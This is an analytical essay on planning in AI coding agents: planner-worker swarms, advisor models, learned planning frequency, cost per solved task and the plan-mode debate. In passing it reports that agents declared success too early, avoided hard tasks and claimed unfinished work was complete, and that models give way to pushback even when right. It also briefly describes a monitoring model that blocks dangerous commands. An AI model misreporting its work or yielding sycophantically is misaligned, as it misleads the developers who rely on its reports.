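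The largest reported savings come from Cursor. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes an experiment in which groups of agents rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database, in the Rust programming language. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Planner agents divided the work, and worker agents wrote the code. Cursor then graded each database on a hidden suite of millions of queries.

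With GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, the project cost $10,565. With Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as the worker, it cost $1,339. The cost of the workers fell from $9,373 to $411, which accounts for 97% of the saving. The four combinations of models that Cursor tried had passed between 73% and 85% of the suite after four hours, and all eventually passed 100%.

These results show that a cheap model can do most of the work on a very large project when a stronger one directs it. Cursor didn't try Composer 2.5 in both roles, so it's unclear whether the stronger planner was necessary. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 without a cheaper partner, but it graded those runs only informally and drew no conclusions about their quality. SQLite's code is public, so the models may have seen it in training.

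The project cost substantially more with Fable 5 as the planner than with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 cost about twice as much per token but used so few tokens that planning cost slightly less. The workers, which ran Composer 2.5 in both cases, then used several times as many tokens. Perhaps the shorter plans left more for the workers to figure out, but this comparison can't establish that.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* describes the opposite arrangement, in which the cheaper model runs the job and calls a stronger one when it gets stuck. The advisor receives the shared context and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, but never uses tools. On the date bug, the cheaper model might call the advisor only after the year-first test failed. Claude Sonnet with an Opus advisor solved 2.7 percentage points more tasks on SWE-bench Multilingual than Sonnet alone, and cost 11.9% less per task.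 The gain could be chance unless Anthropic repeated the runs, but the cost saving doesn't depend on the gain.

Mixing models can also help without a separate planner. In *SWE-Edit* (2026), GPT-5 directs the whole task and delegates only file viewing and editing to GPT-5-mini. Over three runs per setup, this raised the success rate and lowered the cost compared with a single agent. Savings from using a cheaper model for part of the work therefore aren't necessarily evidence that planning helps.

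### Planners and workers on long projects

Cursor's engineers developed their planner-worker design by trial and error while using agents to build a web browser. The engineers report no controlled comparisons of the designs, but they describe in some detail how each one failed.

The engineers first asked Opus 4.5 to write a detailed plan for the browser, then repeatedly told it to keep going. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the model lost track of its work and often declared success far too early. The engineers next gave many agents equal status and a shared file for claiming tasks. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the speed of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. The agents also avoided difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes.

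Adding a planner solved many of these problems. The planner wrote the whole plan at the start and gave it to a lead agent, which assigned the work. But the system could move only as fast as its slowest worker and adjusted poorly to new problems. The engineers then removed the planner and let the lead agent plan as it went, while also supervising workers, reviewing code and merging changes. The lead agent began to stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself and claim that unfinished work was complete.

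In the final design, planners never write code, and they keep planning until the work ends. A planner can hand part of its job to another planner. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code, then sends the planner a report that includes any concerns or departures from the instructions. The planner uses this report to decide what to do next.

This history suggests that a plan that changes with the work is better than one written at the start. However, the engineers also changed models, prompts and coordination rules, and any of these changes may explain the improvement.

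Planners alone weren't enough, either. Both an older and a newer version of Cursor's swarm used planners and workers to rebuild SQLite. With Grok 4.5, the older version produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, concentrated in files that had grown very large. Its planners also duplicated each other's work, leaving the project with three separate SQL packages. The newer version had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. Cursor had told the newer version's planners to make design decisions themselves and never let two parts of the project settle the same question. It had also built a new version control system and added agents to resolve conflicts and break up oversized files, so better planning was only one of several changes.

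Anthropic took a different approach with the harness that later dropped sprints but kept its planner. The original version enforced results and left the steps to the model. Its planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, leaving out most technical detail because the engineer worried that an early mistake would spread through the code. Before each sprint, the agent writing the code and an evaluator agreed on the criteria for finished work, and one sprint had 27. The evaluator then used the running application and graded it, and the sprint failed if any grade fell below a fixed threshold.

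The engineer compared this system with a single agent by asking both for a tool for making retro video games. The planner turned the one-sentence request into 16 features spread over ten sprints. The single agent produced a game that didn't respond to the controls, while the full system's game was playable. The full system cost more than 20 times as much and had an evaluator that the single agent lacked. To isolate the planner's contribution, Anthropic would have to give the single agent the same specification and grade both applications against it.

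## Deciding when a plan is worth its cost

Most of the designs so far settle in advance whether the agent will plan. The developer turns on plan mode or the harness requires a list, and the agent then writes a plan for a typo fix as well as for a rewrite. In Runpod's test, planning every time more than doubled the bill. An agent could instead decide for each task, if it could tell which tasks are worth planning.

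### Planning as a choice at every step

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, describe an agent that makes this choice before every action. They divide its behaviour into three policies, or ways of choosing an output:

- The decision policy keeps the current plan or calls for a new one.
- The planning policy writes the new plan.
- The acting policy picks the next action, given the current plan.

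In a single reply, one language model decides whether to plan, writes any new plan, and chooses the next action. If the reply opens with a plan, the harness stores it in place of the old one; otherwise it keeps the old plan.

A new plan is worth writing when its expected benefit is greater than its cost. The benefit is

A = E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)]

where V is the reward the agent can expect from that point on. The cost is

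C = C(tokens) + C(latency) + C(noise)

The noise term covers the harm from changing course too often. It grows as the agent plans more often and shrinks as the plans get better.

On the date bug, a second plan written right after the first would mostly repeat it, so A would be close to zero. Once the year-first test fails, the old plan is missing a step, and a new one could help a lot. The model never calculates these values, but training is supposed to make it choose roughly as if it had.

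### Always, never and every few steps

Paglieri and colleagues tested how often an agent should plan in two main environments. One is a maze-like graph in which the agent sees only nearby points and must reach a target. The other is Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters to unlock 22 achievements. The table shows average results on Crafter, first for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with no special training and then for versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained in different ways.

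| Model and training | When it plans | Reward | Output tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 70B, none | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, none | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, none | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, imitation | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B, imitation | When it chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
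| 8B, both | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, both | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

For the 70B model, planning every four steps earned a higher reward than planning at every step or never planning. But even this interval, the best one, raised the reward by only about 10% over never planning and used 20 times as many tokens. Planning at every step used about 70 times as many tokens as never planning, for almost the same reward.

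The graph gives some support to the idea that planning too often adds noise. The agent that planned at every step doubled back more than any other, as it would if it kept changing its plan. Agents that never planned also doubled back a lot.

Paglieri and colleagues report a "Goldilocks" zone of intermediate planning frequencies across models and environments, which seems to overstate their results a little. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the graph task when it never planned or planned roughly once, at the start. The 8B Llama model got sharply worse on Crafter and a set of text games as it planned more often. The best frequency evidently depends on the model and the task, and is sometimes close to zero.

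### Training the decision

Paglieri and colleagues tried to get agents to plan at the right moments with instructions such as "plan only when necessary", but the models tended to settle into planning always or never.

The 8B model then went through two stages of training. In the first, it learned to imitate the 70B model, which had played 1,024 games of Crafter, planning at intervals of two to twelve steps. One version learned only the actions, and another learned the same actions together with the plans. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model played the game itself, and training reinforced behavior that earned more reward.

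Both imitation and reinforcement learning were necessary. With reinforcement learning alone, the model that could choose when to plan scored 0.210, while the one that never planned scored 0.274. The choosing model also used 21 times as many tokens. With imitation first, the choosing model reached 0.387 and the never-planning model 0.298. This second comparison is the fairest in the study, because the two versions learned from the same actions and had the same kind of further training. The small choosing model also scored slightly higher than the 70B model, which reached 0.379, but only the small model had trained on Crafter.

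When the researchers penalized the agent for the tokens in its plans, it wrote fewer and shorter plans, and its score hardly changed. They suggest that a well-trained agent has learned to plan without writing the plan out. If so, the written plans may have been most useful as training material.

None of these tasks involves a repository, and the terms don't transfer directly to coding agents. Paglieri and colleagues count the ReAct loop as planning at every step because the model reasons before each action, while their "never" agent outputs only actions. A coding agent in direct execution usually reasons as it goes, so it is closer to their "always" agent. Crafter also changes while the agent acts, as monsters arrive and hunger sets in. A codebase mostly stays the same until the agent edits it, so a plan for the date bug should stay accurate longer.

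### Planning after a failed attempt

Coding researchers have mostly replaced the judgement about whether to plan with a rule. In *PaT* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model attempts the problem directly several times and checks the programs against tests that it also writes. If one program passes every test, the work is done. If all of them fail, a planner splits the problem into smaller ones, and the procedure repeats on each. *AdaCoder* (2025) follows a similar order and bases each new plan on the type and text of the last error.

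Yoon and colleagues compared their rule with FunCoder, a method that always plans first. Each problem was to write a short Python function. Costs are relative to one direct attempt by the same model.

| Method | Qwen3 4B, success | Qwen3 4B, cost | Qwen3 32B, success | Qwen3 32B, cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct | 76.1% | 1.0 | 83.4% | 1.0 |
| Best of five direct attempts | 77.0% | 3.4 | 85.6% | 3.5 |
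| Plan first | 81.2% | 8.3 | 87.7% | 8.9 |
| Plan after failure | 83.1% | 4.9 | 88.4% | 5.1 |

Planning only after a failure used less compute than planning first and was at least as successful. It beat picking the best of five attempts by about 6 points for the small model and 3 for the large one, so extra attempts don't explain all of the improvement.

Direct generation still costs much less per solved problem. With the small model, planning after failures cost more than four times as much per solution, and each additional problem solved cost as much as 54 direct attempts. That may be reasonable for a fix someone needs but far too expensive for a batch of routine tasks.

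The rule depends on the quality of the tests that trigger it. With the 4B model, the generated tests were free of errors on 63.4% of HumanEval problems. On the rest, a correct program could fail a wrong test and trigger unnecessary planning, much as bad reproduction tests misled the agents in Liu and colleagues' study. It is worse when the tests miss a real error. In Valente's renaming task, the visible tests passed while other uses of the old name were still broken, so a rule triggered by test failures would never have called the planner.

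### Choosing the moment in a repository

*PAUSE* (2026) works on repository repairs and uses a different trigger, the agent's first edit to the source code. At that point it generates one plan from the investigation the agent has already done, and the same agent continues with its conversation and files intact. On the date bug, the plan would arrive after the agent had read `parser.py` and before it had broken anything. This avoids a second round of exploration, but whether to plan at all is still fixed in advance.

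Other systems let the model decide whether to plan. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) can call a planning subagent, and call it again if a test failure reveals a deeper problem. Its developers had tried a separate plan mode, but the agent sometimes failed to leave it and got stuck without permission to write. Ronacher (2025) found that the model in Claude Code can also enter plan mode by itself. Fan and colleagues asked for a plan only on nontrivial tasks and left the model to decide which tasks were nontrivial.

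There is little reason yet to trust a model's judgement about when to plan. The models in Paglieri and colleagues' tests couldn't follow an instruction to plan only when necessary. Those that Oota and colleagues tested on coding tasks were poor at choosing a type of plan. None of these coding systems trains the model to make the decision.

### What extra thinking costs

In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) measured the effect of instructions that ask for more thought while keeping the task the same. They ran six large open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 5 on 24 coding tasks with hidden tests, for 4,644 valid runs. The main experiments used two harnesses, Claude Code and a leaner one called PI.DEV.

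One of the prompts, which resembles a request for a plan, told the agent to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best. With this prompt, all six open models produced 2.4 to 7.4 times as many reasoning tokens. A typical run included about three more strategies that the agent worked out and then discarded.

Asking for alternatives led to extra work but didn't raise the success rate, which was 95.2%, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary prompt. The ordinary prompt did better in 26 matched combinations of task, model and harness and worse in 13, excluding ties. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time. An apparent gain of 4.8 percentage points on hard tasks shrank to 0.4 when the researchers checked it on runs they hadn't used to define "hard".

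The baseline was already 96.5%, though, which left little room to improve. The benchmark also has few tasks where the choice of architecture matters, which is where comparing approaches should help. The result is good evidence against asking for alternatives on routine work, but it provides little evidence about whether to ask for them in a redesign.

Other instructions also wasted effort. Telling the agent to think deeply roughly doubled the reasoning text without adding hypotheses, evidence or checks. Asking for certainty made agents recheck what they had already settled, and in the worst case one reran a passing test suite six times. The waste came from the work the prompts requested rather than their length, since repeating the task at greater length added almost no overhead.

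Telling an agent to limit its work can also make it fail. A prompt that set a scope, asked for the smallest sufficient change and said when to stop did no harm on clearly specified tasks. But on an ambiguous task, agents given this prompt failed the hidden tests in three of five runs because they hadn't opened the file containing the requirements. With the ordinary prompt, none of the five runs failed.

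The harness mattered more than any of this. At similar success rates, Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per solved task as PI.DEV because it sent far more fixed text with each request and took more turns. The savings from controlling reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks privately, also depended on the harness. A third harness, DeepSeek Harness, asks for intensive reasoning by default. Controlling effort there cut Sonnet 5's cost from about $0.28 to $0.07 per run, and all 15 runs succeeded either way. The same control saved only about 19% in Claude Code. In a separate test on harder SWE-bench tasks, more effort helped some models on some tasks and only raised the cost elsewhere.

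### Average and marginal cost

Weinberger and Hozez argue from these results that developers should judge an agent by its cost per solved task. Token count alone is a poor target because using fewer tokens can also reduce success, as it did on the ambiguous task.

Whether to plan depends on what the extra money buys, which the average cost per solved task does not show. In the invented example from the opening section, planning raised that average, but the extra $50 bought 20 more solutions at $2.50 each. That is clearly worth it for a developer who would otherwise spend an afternoon on each of those 20 bugs. A developer with an endless supply of equally useful tasks would solve more of them by spending the $50 on direct attempts instead.

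Weinberger and Hozez also propose, but have not tested, a small controller trained to make such decisions during a run. Its inputs would include test results, repeated commands and the money spent so far, and it would choose among actions such as raising the effort, asking for more evidence or stopping.

### The argument over plan mode

Developers are also arguing about plan mode from their own experience. *Plan mode is dead* (Nadeem, 2026) describes Nuanced, a desktop coding app that Nadeem built in the belief that planning would become the most important part of programming with AI. The app talked the user through the decisions, wrote a lasting specification and then built from it. Users had little interest in the specification, which was long, AI-generated and tiring to read. Nuanced added a tour to explain it, but the tour only put more text on the screen.

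Nadeem now thinks plan modes served both to give the model precise instructions and to help people understand their software. The instructions are becoming obsolete, in Nadeem's view, because models can explore a codebase and make sensible assumptions by themselves. Planning matters more than ever for helping people understand their software, but Nadeem considers a plan mode the wrong tool for this. People learn by trying something and seeing what happens, and a plan mode makes them finish thinking before they start.

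The second argument is better. It is also compatible with much shorter plans, since Nadeem's evidence comes from one product whose plans are very long. Readers wouldn't lose attention over a five-line plan about hyphenated dates.

Jeff (2026), in *N things I believe about coding with LLMs*, argues more bluntly that the model plans without being told to, and that a developer will discover a bad plan faster by reading the code than by reading a description of it. This is surely right for the date bug, because the fix is a few lines. But for a change to forty files, the plan might take a minute to read and the code might take a day.

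*Plan Mode Is A Trap* (2026) describes an interview in which 10 to 15 candidates built a small web app with whatever AI tools they liked. The more time they spent planning, the longer and more complicated the building became. The post doesn't explain why. Long plans may produce bloated software, or the candidates who were least sure what to build may have struggled with both planning and building.

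The strongest defence of review is Tane's *How I Use Claude Code* (2026), written after about nine months of using it as a main development tool. Tane never lets the model write code before approving a written plan, and calls this the most important part of the workflow because it prevents wasted effort and keeps a person in control. *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, Anthropic's lesson for engineers, argues that when a team has no written plan, only one engineer knows the approach until a reviewer sees it as finished code, when changing it is slow. Jeff's point about speed doesn't remove this problem, since a colleague can't correct an approach that nobody has written down.

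The two sides may disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. *Planning Mode in Practice* (2026) recommends plan mode for large refactors and unfamiliar codebases, but calls it friction for changes such as adding a missing null check, where planning would take ten times as long as the work. This advice is consistent with the cost figures, but it is a practitioner's rule of thumb.

### Plans that hide their guesses

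Review works only if the reviewer can see what there is to disagree with. Leth (2026), in *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything*, warns that a model presents considered and arbitrary choices in the same tone. While Leth was building an app, the model proposed keeping the user's categories in the app's settings, which looked sensible. Leth then asked what would happen with two devices and learned that the categories wouldn't sync because settings don't. The categories had to move into the app's main data model, which added several requirements.

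According to Leth, the model often gives way when a developer challenges its plan, even if the plan was right, and produces good reasons for the new position. The developer then learns nothing from its agreement. Leth therefore has a rule that the model can't reverse its position because of pushback alone and must explain what led to the change.

*Waypoint* (2026) tries to make plans easier to question. It tells the agent to check a finished plan for hidden assumptions, collapse the details that only the agent needs and replace copied code with links. This could help with both Leth's complaint and Nadeem's. But the model can only list assumptions that it notices. A plan for Leth's app might never have mentioned that it assumed a single device, and a person who had built syncing apps had to ask about it.

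Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. This suggests that people read plans with some care, though some of the rejections could be small corrections, because users request a change by declining the plan and continuing to plan. The rejection rate doesn't measure whether reviewing plans leads to better code.

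### Did Claude Code drop plan mode?

A change to Claude Code complicated the dispute. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that auto mode replaced plan mode as the default a few days after Nadeem's post reached the front page of the forum Hacker News. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions so that the developer doesn't have to approve each one.

Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and later for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions generally. According to Anthropic's documentation, the earlier built-in default was not plan mode but Manual mode, which asks the developer before most edits and commands. Plan mode is still available and works alongside auto mode, and a developer can make it the starting mode for a project.

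Anthropic justified the change on grounds of safety and convenience. In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers caught a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. That is a good reason to stop relying on people to approve commands one at a time. It has no bearing on whether they should read a plan first. (Auto mode does encourage the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so it may make plan review less of a habit.)

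### What 400,000 sessions can't show

The largest body of data on how people use a coding agent comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

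The 70% figure measures who makes planning decisions. It doesn't show that human planning makes coding agents work, because Anthropic doesn't compare sessions that began with a plan against sessions that didn't. A planning decision in this sense doesn't require a written plan. Someone who types "fix the date bug, and keep year-first dates working" has made at least two such decisions, and the agent may then start editing at once.

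Even that comparison could mislead in either direction. People probably plan more on hard tasks, which fail more often, and this would make planning look harmful. Experts may plan more and also succeed more for other reasons, which would make it look helpful. In the study, sessions reached verified success 15% of the time when the person seemed a novice and 28% to 33% of the time when the person seemed intermediate or above. These figures are adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the person worked in software, but the adjustments can't capture everything that makes one bug harder than another.

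Verified success is also a flawed measure, because it depends on evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests or a user confirming the result. A person who states at the start what counts as finished will tend to leave more of that evidence, whether or not the code is any better.

*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), which examined plan files in open-source projects, proposes a more direct comparison. Within one Salesforce project, researchers would compare how quickly the team merged changes with and without a plan file, and how often it had to undo them, controlling for the author and the size of the change. This comparison would be useful, but the developers still chose which changes deserved a plan. Controlling for size could also hide a benefit if planning helps by keeping changes small. Assigning plans to a random half of the changes would avoid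 both problems.
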